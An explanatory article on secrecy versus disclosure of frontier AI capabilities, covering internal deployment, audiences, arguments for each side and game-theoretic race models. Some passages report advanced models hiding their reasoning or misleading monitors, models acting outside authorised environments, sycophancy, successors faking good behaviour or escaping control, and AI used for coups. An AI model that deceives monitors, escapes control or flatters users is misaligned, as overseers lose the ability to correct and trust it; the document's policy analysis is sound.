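# Secrecy versus transparency about frontier AI capabilities as a safety strategy

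## What can be kept secret about an AI model, and from whom

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. It learns what a new model can do long before anyone else does, and in the meantime it has to decide whom to tell. Capability disclosure means telling someone outside the developer what a model can do, with or without letting them use it. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much to disclose. Some argue that hiding capabilities slows their spread and eases the race between companies. Others argue that secret development escapes outside checks, leads rivals to misjudge each other and gives a few people unaccountable power.

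For years the question mostly concerned the months before a product launch, but it now also covers models that may never be released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people inside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house permanently. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

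### From training to release

A language model starts with pretraining, which adjusts a vast set of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. The weights make up the trained model, so anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run it. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant that behaves more or less as the company wants. The developer saves snapshots of the model along the way. Anthropic also makes a "helpful only" version with no safeguards, as it explained in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026).

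At this point hardly anyone outside the project knows much about the model, but its weights can already be stolen. The evaluation organisation METR pointed out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a company can end a risky use by switching the model off, but the weights it holds could still be stolen even if it never trains or uses the model again. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of its model GPT-6 Astra and isolated the development work more strictly than before.

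Some internal tests measure capability, such as skill at finding flaws in software, and others measure alignment, roughly whether the model does what its developers intend. METR complained in 2025 that many company safety policies concentrated on tests before public release, which do not address harm that begins earlier. Since then, Anthropic has held a 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before letting staff at large use an early version on February 24, 2026. This was the first time it had held such a review before internal use. OpenAI made an alignment evaluation a condition of any internal use of Astra.

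Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was deployed internally for six months. Outsiders know least about a model at this stage. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), people normally learn about a product when it enters the market, users report on it, researchers take it apart, and journalists and competitors examine it. None of this happens while a model is used only internally, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them and what its employees leak.

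Some models never leave that stage. Developers usually release the others gradually. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, and then to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. OpenAI offered Astra first to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying customers access within days, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

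A developer can release a model to the public and still keep some of its capabilities hidden from ordinary users. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5, the version for general use, routes certain requests about biology, chemistry and hacking to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

Developers normally publish a system card, which describes a model's test results and risks, with each major release. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the overall danger from all its models. A developer can publish either kind of document before a launch or without one. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card but declined to make the model generally available, and OpenAI publicly described Astra's safeguards before releasing the model.

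### The kinds of information

In 2017, when the leading AI companies still presented much of their latest work at conferences, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described openness as "a vector with multiple dimensions" in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. A project can be more or less open about its science, source code, data, safety techniques, capabilities, expectations of progress, goals and plans, and governance. Openness about safety techniques seemed good to him as long as it did not give too much else away, and openness about goals and governance was generally welcome. He thought openness about capabilities had mixed effects. He worried most about the free circulation of code and algorithms, because it could make the race to develop advanced AI closer in its last stages.

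The list omits model weights. It also omits what a company does with a model before selling it, which mattered much less in 2017. This section distinguishes six things that could be kept secret: the model's existence, its test results, its weights, its training methods, its internal use and the evidence that it is safe.

The least a company can disclose about a model is that it exists. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had an internal "Model 2", apparently stronger than its top public model. Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), reported that staff used it heavily and that the company had no plans to release it. A model's results can also reveal that it exists. When an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, outsiders learned something about what the company had in-house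 without receiving the model, a test score or any details of its training.

When reporting test results, a company can disclose only what it knows. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements. Stix and colleagues had similarly expected that, without systematic testing, developers might discover what an internal model can do only by using it. Outsiders sometimes mistake a company's ignorance for concealment, and a duty to disclose would not give the company the knowledge it lacks.

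Weights and training methods are both technical secrets, but they leak in different ways. Weights are stored in files, which a company can encrypt and restrict access to. Training methods (the techniques, data choices and algorithms behind a model) are knowledge that employees take with them when they leave or mention in office chat. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) recounts how a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and obtained information about how its researchers design models. A competitor that buys access to a better model can also acquire part of its ability without obtaining the weights, by training its own model on the better model's answers. This is called distillation, and Fable 5 diverts requests for it too.

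Internal use covers the jobs a company gives its models and the freedom it allows them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest asking how long the models run without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They also suggest asking how much of a company's computing power goes to internal models, but concede that this is sensitive because it exposes research strategy and a sudden jump might push competitors to accelerate.

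The same paper distinguishes between two kinds of safety evidence. Accounts of how a company shapes its model's behaviour will generally not expose a particular weakness, but details of the monitors and filters that catch violations could help an attacker, or the model itself, evade them. Companies handle this by redacting information before publication. Anthropic cut some text from a risk assessment of Mythos Preview for safety, because it might increase misuse. It cut other text for reasons unrelated to safety, because the text was commercially sensitive and of too little public benefit to justify release.

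### The audiences

Anything a company tells the public, it also tells competitors and foreign governments. It can instead disclose information confidentially to a government or evaluator that has agreed not to publish it. Most of the interesting positions between secrecy and transparency depend on this kind of disclosure.

Different audiences need, or could exploit, different information. Rival companies would gain most from training methods and early notice of a competitor's plans. The public can often make do with far less. METR gives the example of image generators. People who know that a model can produce photorealistic fakes can be suitably distrustful of pictures without knowing how the model makes them. Scientists want enough detail to repeat an experiment, which a table of scores doesn't provide.

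Foreign governments may steal information about a model even when it is kept from the public. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that a state would have to steal internal models to catch up with the leaders rather than just follow closely behind. It also describes US policymakers as "flying blind" about those models. A foreign intelligence service could therefore end up knowing more about an American system than the American government does.

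Access to information about a model can also differ within the home government. Government organisations tested Mythos Preview, but US Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained in a September letter that Anthropic had not said how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised closed environment. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem for regulators, who need information to oversee internal systems but could compel companies to supply it only through oversight.

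Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety evidence, usually see more than the public but less than the developer. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it listed its public evidence separately from a nonpublic document that Anthropic had supplied. Readers can see METR's verdict but only some of the evidence behind it. Charnock and colleagues think such confidentiality can make companies less averse to scrutiny. That seems right, but it means everyone else has to trust the evaluator.

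To see how the two lists combine, suppose a company trains a model called Heron and uses it in-house without selling it.

| About Heron | Anyone who reads the company's website | Home regulator | Third-party evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test results | Main scores | All scores | All scores, and may run its own tests |
| Weights | No | No | No, but may put questions to the model |
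| Training methods | No | No | Outline, in confidence |
| Internal use | One general paragraph | Regular summary | Sample of records |
| Safety evidence | Redacted version | Full version | Full version |

AI companies can't be ranked on a single scale of openness, because each may disclose different things to different people. Nobody outside the company can get Heron, yet its regulator knows more about it than about many products on sale. A second company sells its model to anyone with a credit card but publishes no test results. Its customers can learn a lot about the model by trial and error, while its regulator doesn't know how well the safeguards work.

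Releasing a model's weights is different from disclosing what the model can do. Once a company posts weights online, anyone with the hardware can run or alter the model, and the company cannot recall the copies. A developer can post the weights and say nothing about training or tests, or publish every test result and guard the weights closely. An argument against open weights is therefore not by itself an argument against disclosing capabilities. Bostrom's warnings about a tighter race are mainly about freely available algorithms and code, and he noted that better planning by society requires openness only about a project's plans and capabilities.

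### Why internal use matters

All this is more pressing because companies now use their new models to build the next ones, rather than only testing them in private. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software, and that the company considered its research significantly faster as a result. By the middle of that month, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agents' labour for every human workday, according to a company figure cited by Liberty (2026) in the newsletter *Living One Model Ahead*. The same newsletter quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available. He said it had brought some of the team's plans forward by six months.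 Other models also had a significant role in supervising Astra's training.

Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of release. What a company does with its best model today helps determine which products exist next year and how soon they appear, so observers who see only the products learn about its progress late.

Companies may also run internal models with fewer restrictions than the models they sell. Some internal models have not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and some can change the company's code or launch training runs. Charnock and colleagues warn that a misaligned or compromised model in that position could plant weaknesses in software or corrupt the data used to train its successor. Because the company may keep adjusting such a model without issuing numbered versions, it has no obvious point at which to test the model or report on it.

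This has led to some disagreement over definitions. Stix and colleagues, like Kwon and Casper, count a deployment as internal only if the system is available exclusively within the company. Charnock and colleagues include any model that does "privileged tasks" such as AI research or generating training data, even if outsiders can buy it too. The wider definition has a practical advantage, because under the narrower one a model stops counting as internally deployed on launch day, even though the company may keep giving it permissions that no customer will ever have.

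In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 participants gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep these models internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and participants also said that the need for revenue, leaks by insiders, and an industry culture of boasting about what its models can do work against secrecy.

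## The arguments for secrecy and for disclosure

Companies have commercial reasons to keep their best models to themselves. Whether this also makes the world safer is a separate question, as is whether they should keep quiet about what the models can do. Hardly anyone in the debate defends total secrecy or total openness, and both sides want to keep the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists. They disagree mostly about how widely to share test results, safety research and access to the models.

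### What imitators learn from an announcement

The case for secrecy starts from the fact that true information can do harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) catalogues the ways this can happen. A blueprint for a bomb is dangerous because someone can follow it, but a capable developer may need only the general idea. Just showing that something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. Even drawing attention to a well-known idea can be harmful, because an adversary has many options and doesn't know which are worth pursuing.

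The same reasoning applies to AI research, where most attempts fail. Suppose a company announces that its model can find software flaws that experts have missed. Even if the announcement contains no technical detail, rivals now know that this is possible and can justify spending more to work out how. If the company says nothing, proliferation (the spread of a capability to other actors by theft, imitation or independent discovery) should take longer.

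Bostrom saw that secrecy can also fail. An adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the secret is valuable and work harder to get it. Secrets may also leak faster as the leader pulls further ahead. If a country can't keep more than about one generation of weapons secret, inventing new generations faster won't lengthen its lead, and both sides will reach the more destructive weapons sooner. An AI company in that position would need to slow down as well as keep its work secret. Bostrom catalogued these harms but didn't try to estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of information.

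In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped start the evaluation group that became METR, wrote that he thought information about what models can do improves understanding more than it speeds up progress. He argued that people who build models already have a good sense of what they can do, so published results mainly inform outsiders. The most enthusiastic developers were already limited by shortages of chips, money and trained researchers, whereas government and company policy depends heavily on clear evidence. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing this information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harms.

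Christiano also argued that slower progress later partly offsets any speed-up now, because early investment uses up the easy improvements. For AI agents, he guessed that speeding up progress by one day now would slow it by half a day later, when time would be worth more.

This argument seems fairly strong for the models Christiano had in mind, which were already in use, because a rival's engineers can learn about a public model by trying it. It is weaker for internal models, which those engineers have never used, so they may learn a good deal from a report on one.

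### Locking down the laboratories

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for tighter security in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that a lead provides a margin for safety. American developers with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months on alignment research at the critical moment, but theft can suddenly cut that lead to one or two months, leaving no room for the extra research.

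Aschenbrenner worried most about theft just before an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress becomes extremely fast. If China stole a model capable of such research, it could start an intelligence explosion of its own, and both countries would then hurry through the most dangerous stage of development.

He wanted to protect weights and training methods, and thought the methods were more urgent because companies were already inventing the ones that would matter. He estimated that these secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. He also thought companies could keep them, because perhaps only dozens of people need to know the key details of a given breakthrough, and trading firms already guard secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

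Some people object that strict security would slow American companies down. Aschenbrenner replied that a 10% slowdown may be bad for one company among competitors, but if every company accepts it, the country keeps 90% of its speed and doesn't lose its lead to thieves. His reply leaves out the effect on safety research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* (2025) notes that security strong enough to stop a state would slow that research a lot too.

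Jordan, in *Peter Jordan's Quick takes*, argues that better security increases the reward for racing, because nobody would gain much by paying to train a model if anyone could easily steal it. The incentive is real, but that extreme case is a poor guide to the present, since companies have invested enormous sums even though their security, on Aschenbrenner's account, was little better than a random startup's.

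Even if Aschenbrenner is right, a company could follow all his advice and still tell the public what its models can do. Anyone who wants to hide capabilities as well has to show that disclosing them would itself cause harm, either by helping imitators or by provoking someone.

### Provoking rivals, the public or the state

Race pressure is the incentive to cut safety work to stay ahead of a rival or catch up with one. A visible lead could increase this pressure. A company that learns it is six months behind may drop some of the testing it might have kept if it believed it was level.

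Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, used to accept a version of this argument. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thought openness about AGI would cause an intense race, and that the winner would be someone who had cut corners on safety or was willing to use AGI aggressively to take power from others.

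Secrecy can lead a rival to miscalculate, though. A government that can't see what another country's companies have built may assume the worst and speed up its own work, or assume too little and be caught unprepared. The effect Bostrom described, in which concealing something signals that it is valuable, would make this danger worse. But he also noted that Cold War powers may have kept their intentions somewhat ambiguous because uncertainty made their threats more effective.

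Early news may also alarm the public or lead the government to step in. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will fear a backlash, general chaos, and being slowed or shut down. These motives sound self-serving, but a careful company might also reasonably fear that a less careful government would seize its work, or that a hasty ban would stop it but not its reckless competitors.

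By keeping its capabilities secret, the company would be deciding for everyone else whether alarm is justified, with a great deal of its own money at stake. If the public would want to stop a project after learning the facts, the public may be panicking, or the project may be one that should stop. The people running it are badly placed to tell which.

### When safety research gives away methods

Some safety evidence is hard to publish without also helping people build more powerful systems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on alignment, did more to act on this concern than almost anyone else. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018), it announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific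 safety benefit.

MIRI was studying what it would take to build an AI system whose aims people could direct. It thought it should share its ideas widely if they resembled interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors and makes calculations more trustworthy but not faster. But its ideas might instead resemble probability theory, which helped researchers invent modern machine learning, though it wasn't enough by itself to classify pictures. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which kind of idea it would find, and thought the consequences might take five or ten years to become clear, so it preferred long delays before sharing its work.

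It also gave a psychological reason. Researchers reported that they had been shying away from ideas that might prove dangerous, and that they thought more freely when everyone in the room knew the discussion would stay private. Under the new policy, they could have an idea first and decide afterwards whether to publish it.

MIRI expected this policy to have serious drawbacks. It would get less feedback from outside scientists, find it harder to recruit and raise money, and lose the chance to speed up other people's safety work. It also admitted that waiting makes it more likely that someone else will duplicate the work. MIRI later said that the programme the policy was meant to protect had largely failed, although that doesn't show that secrecy was the cause. By January 2024 MIRI had made policy and communications its top focus, and one of its stated aims was to share its views with a broad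 audience.

MIRI's argument for secrecy is about ideas, so it applies much more strongly to a paper explaining how to shape a model's goals than to a report that a model failed an alignment test. A company can usually publish the test result without the explanation.

### Who checks the work

Kokotajlo's essay argues for disclosure by describing how a secret AGI project would unfold. He thinks there is a good chance that someone will train AGI before 2030. In April 2025 he guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after first having it. He expected leaders to wait longer to announce AGI, and meanwhile to use it to build even stronger systems. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for judging whether the systems were trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and White House officials would read their reports and decide which warnings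 to take seriously.

He divides alignment failures into two kinds, according to whether the system tries to stop people from noticing and fixing the fault. Failures where it does are worse, and a single one could be catastrophic once systems are more capable than people and have wide permissions. He expects hurried and largely automated development to produce at least a few of these. He therefore thinks the most likely outcome of secrecy is a misaligned superhuman system that a small group of overconfident people believes to be safe.

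Kokotajlo thinks openness could put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower on the problem. That multiplier is a guess, and outside researchers would need access to the models as well as published scores to contribute fully. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* (2025) notes that OpenAI's tests missed an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. External experts might have spotted it. Transformer also points out that biosecurity specialists need to hear at once if a model can explain new routes to biological weapons, so that they have time to prepare. It called transparency the only viable check on companies in the absence of binding rules. California and New York have since passed some rules, so "only" is too strong.

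A defender of secrecy can reply by proposing confidential disclosure to a government or a third-party evaluator. This would provide some expert scrutiny without informing rivals, but not the scrutiny of thousands of researchers working independently.

### Small groups with a great deal of power

Kokotajlo's second worry is that even if the secret project succeeds and its systems are aligned, they would be aligned with a tiny group of people, who could use them to take over the US government. He thinks even well-meaning leaders would be tempted by smaller abuses, such as asking their AI how to avoid being put on trial for earlier recklessness.

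*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) examines how AI could help a small group seize power. Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse. AI systems that could do those jobs would remove this check. The paper describes three routes: leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal to them personally, someone could build secret loyalties into widely used systems, or a few people could have exclusive access to capabilities in areas such as hacking, strategy and weapons design. Secrecy most directly increases the risk from the third route, since other institutions can't guard against a capability they don't know exists. It also makes hidden loyalties harder to find.

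Telling the government may not solve the problem. Kokotajlo expects ambitious company leaders to bring the president in early, because a president already involved in the project will see a whistleblower as a traitor. A reader commenting on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argued that an honest report to the president would just move the overwhelming power from the company to the White House. The reader thought going public might not help either, because the government could take control anyway, and no existing voting system could turn humanity's wishes into instructions for a superhuman machine.

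The objection shows that disclosure can't guarantee a fair distribution of power, but not that secrecy would do better. Telling only a president is different from telling courts, legislatures and rival companies, which can resist a takeover only if they know enough to see it coming.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

The internal-public gap is the difference, in capability or in months, between a company's best internal model and its best public one. Many safety proposals widen it by requiring companies to test a model before releasing it. In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* argued that delaying public release could be a mistake unless companies also delay internal use.

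A company might use a model internally to develop a stronger successor that is able to take over the world once it is widely deployed. Whether the successor tries to do so depends on its goals, which come from a development process run by the earlier model. By the time anyone tests the successor for public release, it may be capable of faking good behaviour, escaping or outmanoeuvring the people who want to stop it. The better time to intervene is before the earlier model starts doing AI research. Meanwhile, delaying release keeps the public ignorant of how fast AI is advancing and reserves the best tools for the company.

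The AI Futures Project was tentative about this and listed several considerations against it:

- Releasing a model lets criminals and terrorists use it. The project thought that delay reduces this danger in the near term, has an unclear effect over one to five years, and is probably harmful in the long run because society gets less practice with each new level of capability.
- Competitors can use a public model for their own AI research or distil it. This shortens the leader's lead, and the project called it plausibly the biggest downside of release.
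- Delaying release might be a political first step towards delaying internal use. The project asked people who support delay for this reason to acknowledge it, at least to themselves.

It concluded that, on balance, quick release was better for the models of the time, including Claude Mythos Preview. It also said that limited access for selected partners misses most of the benefit. The second claim matters for disclosure because people who see only a withheld model's test results can't use the model, study it freely or check the company's account.

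By November 2026 the models were much stronger. According to Mills, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release the best internal models, which had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought this could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. If the companies kept their strongest systems in-house, outsiders might still get some of the benefit through products for business, science and mathematics.

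The case for withholding such models is that if nobody can reliably control a system, giving it to millions of people adds ways for things to go wrong. But a company that can't control a model in tests also takes a risk by using it internally. Mills reported that some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave monitors a misleading account of it, and quoted a researcher who expected future models to trick their developers successfully. These findings support the AI Futures Project's view that delaying release is not enough, and they are also a reason to tell outsiders what the models can do. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety, and people outside the companies can't judge whether that fear is justified without knowing what the executives know.

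### If rivals are already running flat out

Kokotajlo abandoned his earlier support for secrecy partly because he no longer thinks that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals go faster. He now expects them to be going about as fast as they can anyway. He also came to see that openness isn't all or nothing, so the public could know what the latest systems can do, and scientists could study them, without terrorists getting the weights. And he had underestimated how much even good people would be tempted to abuse the power AGI would give them. He says he is not confident in his new position.

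The argument depends heavily on the claim about speed, which conflates how much a rival can spend with what it spends it on. A rival already using all its money and chips may still be using them on the wrong research. One commenter on Kokotajlo's essay thought his proposals would leak a lot of useful information by pointing competitors in the right direction, helping them raise money and letting them train on the leader's models. Another replied that people in the industry and their investors basically know what is happening already, and that what matters is whether companies would spend more on safety if their competitors were further behind. If they wouldn't, protecting the leader's advantage does little for safety.

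The harm an announcement could do also depends on how seriously rivals already take AGI. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese government probably hadn't yet grasped the importance of AGI and so wasn't making its most extreme efforts at espionage. In that situation, an announcement could do serious harm by alerting a powerful competitor. Ten months later Kokotajlo was assuming that rivals would race pretty much as hard as they could, in which case an announcement could do rather little harm.

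### If foreign spies already know

Kokotajlo expects the Chinese government to find out about an American AGI project whether or not the American public does. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, which was better hidden from Congress than from Stalin. If so, disclosing the project's capabilities and safety arguments would mostly give China information that it already had or that wouldn't help it go faster.

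Aschenbrenner agrees that spies can learn the secrets of companies with weak security, but he draws the opposite policy conclusion and wants to keep the spies out. The two sides disagree partly about whether that is feasible. Combining strict public secrecy with poor security is the worst arrangement from almost any point of view, because adversaries learn what the company is doing while the people who might object to it don't.

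Secrecy could still help even if the best intelligence agencies get past it. Another American company is unlikely to spy as well as a major state, and criminals and smaller countries have even fewer resources. A spy who learns that a model exists may not get its weights or training details. These are mostly reasons to guard technical secrets. They support hiding test results only where the results themselves would help a less capable adversary.

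### The claims in dispute

People disagree partly over values, specifically how much say the public should have in decisions about powerful technology, but mostly over five factual claims.

1. Hiding a capability slows its spread. This requires that rivals gain something from knowing about it, and that the secret lasts long enough to matter.
2. Hiding it eases race pressure. For this to be true, rivals must have some effort in reserve or some safety work left to cut, and must stay calmer when they don't know how far behind they are.
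3. Secrecy costs safety-relevant scrutiny. The size of the cost depends on how often outsiders find problems that a company's own staff miss, and on how much of their work a few evaluators bound to confidentiality could do.
4. Secrecy invites miscalculation, because companies and governments that can't see what others have will guess, and may guess badly wrong in either direction.
5. Secrecy concentrates power in the hands of those who know, whether they run a company or a government.

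## Race models and experiments: what happens when rivals can see each other's progress

Both sides of the argument about race pressure predict how rivals behave when they can or can't see each other's progress. Economists and political scientists have modeled these predictions mathematically, and some have recruited volunteers to compete in simulated races in a laboratory. The models disagree, largely because they make different assumptions about what rivals can see. If rivals learn only that they are about even, they have a reason to cut corners, but they may be able to slow down together if each can check whether the other has slowed down.

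### A race that the highest score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

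Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, while another has a capability of 0.7 and chooses 0.1. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so the first scores 0.4 and the second scores 0.6. The less capable team wins, and its safety level of 0.1 means a 90% chance of disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team's AI works, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster. The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own.

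Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let D be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can overtake by setting its own safety just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the laggard gets s(1 − e). Overtaking pays if

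s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader therefore can't be safer than D/e without tempting the laggard to overtake, and it has no reason to be less safe because it is already winning. It chooses D/e, capped at 1, which is the rule Armstrong and colleagues give.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety level is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety level to 0.05, for a payoff of 0.05. Letting the leader win is worth 0.25 × (1 − 0.8), also 0.05, so the laggard gains nothing by overtaking. If enmity is only 0.4, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%. At an enmity of 0.8, the leader would need a lead of at least 0.8 to be completely safe.

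The paper compares this with two conditions in which teams know less: one where each team knows only its own capability, and one where it doesn't know even that. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 0.8. A higher maximum capability means skill matters more in the race and corner-cutting matters less.

| What each team knows | Maximum capability 1 | Maximum capability 2 |
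|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 37.5% | 0% |
| Only its own | 63% | 27% |
| Everyone's | 59% | 35% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows nothing has to choose a single safety level to cover every position it might be in. It could be so far ahead or behind that cutting safety would gain it nothing. So it compromises, choosing a safety level of 0.625 in the first column.

With two teams, a team that knows its own capability sets its safety level at that capability divided by 1 + e. A weak team with a capability of 0.3 chooses about 0.17, and even a team with the maximum capability of 1 chooses only 0.56. Because the weakest teams cut safety most, the teams' scores are bunched together, so a small cut in safety takes a team past more of its possible rivals.

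When every team's capability is public, races are dangerous when the teams are close. If the maximum capability is high, two teams are more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so public information becomes the riskiest condition, as in the second column.

The abstract overstates what the formulas support when it says that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities. In the first column, revealing everyone's capability slightly lowers the risk. The paper's discussion acknowledges that the order of these two conditions can reverse.

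This matters for secrecy because a company can hide its capabilities from rivals but can hardly hide them from itself. Armstrong and colleagues defended the condition of total ignorance by pointing out that AI researchers in 2013 knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. A frontier developer in 2026 knows much more than that, even if some of its tests no longer register improvements. The relevant comparison is between the bottom two rows of the table, where secrecy can raise or lower the risk, but by less than ten percentage points.

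Enmity has a much larger effect. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.4 in the first column cuts the risk with public information from 59% to 35%. At that lower enmity, hiding capabilities would raise the risk to 52%. According to a footnote in the paper, secrecy can interfere with building trust. If so, secrecy could raise enmity and do more harm than it prevents, even in the model people cite in its favour.

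### When luck can beat a small lead

In real research the best-placed team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the earlier model but drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They write about states competing for a dangerous military technology, and treat advanced AI as one example. Each state's score is still its capability minus its safety level, but the score now only affects the chance of winning:

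chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead in score))

The number m is the race's decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and almost always if m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

If a race's decisiveness, m, is close to zero, cutting safety barely raises a state's chance of winning, so no state does it. Risk is higher in very decisive races, whatever the states know about each other. Whether public information is riskier than private information also depends on m. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, public information is safer when m is below 6 and riskier when it is above 6.

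When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that suspect they are behind, don't know by how much, and gamble. They would have less reason to take the risk if they could see that they were far behind. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from states that discover they are almost level. How far these states cut safety depends on how much doing so improves their chance of winning. If luck plays a large part, cutting safety helps little, and both states quickly become more careful. States with private information respond more slowly as luck becomes more important, because most of them weren't expecting a tie.

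The two papers therefore differ in their assumption about how a race is won. Public information is especially dangerous only if a tiny advantage settles the race and capabilities vary widely enough, as the table above shows.

It is hard to say how decisive the race between AI companies is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to become more decisive as the research matures and people can predict what an extra investment will achieve. They conclude that states should make capabilities public early on and keep them private near the end. This would be awkward to carry out, because rivals will still know where a company stood when it stopped publishing. In 2023 they also warned against hype about AI because experts thought transformative systems were decades away. That reason for treating the race as indecisive no longer looks sound. However, their model has a single prize, whereas an AI company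 that comes second can still sell its product.

One extension of the model fits AI companies better than the basic version, in which only the winner can cause a disaster. In the extension, the loser's safety level also affects the risk, as it would if both sides were testing dangerous systems. Risk then rises in all three information conditions, because each state bears the full competitive disadvantage of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer of them.

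The paper illustrates its predictions with four historical races, one for each combination of public or private information and a small or large gap. The examples make the mechanism easier to believe, but one case per combination is too few to test it.

Both models also take what rivals know as given, but real companies can choose what to reveal. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) finds that a firm would want to announce a breakthrough only if its rival hasn't already announced one and research is costly. Presumably the firm announces to persuade its rival that further spending isn't worthwhile.

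A visible lead can end a race. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that under some conditions even a tiny head start makes rivals give up. Competition survives if a firm that is behind can leap into the lead, or if firms can't monitor each other's investment well. This is another reason hiding capabilities might prolong a race, at least where catching up is difficult. If an AI developer that is behind can overtake the leader with one good idea, seeing the leader's results may not discourage it much.

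### Seeing that a rival has stopped

In the models of AI races described so far, each side chooses its safety level once. But companies can change course, and some of their leaders say they would if others did. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said it was very hard to have an enforceable agreement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and then ask how much the problem depends on what companies can see of each other's progress.

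In one model, two firms develop a technology at the same speed, and each can stop but can't restart. Advancing the technology risks a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits, but using what they have already built is safe. When the risk is high compared with the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop if the other does.

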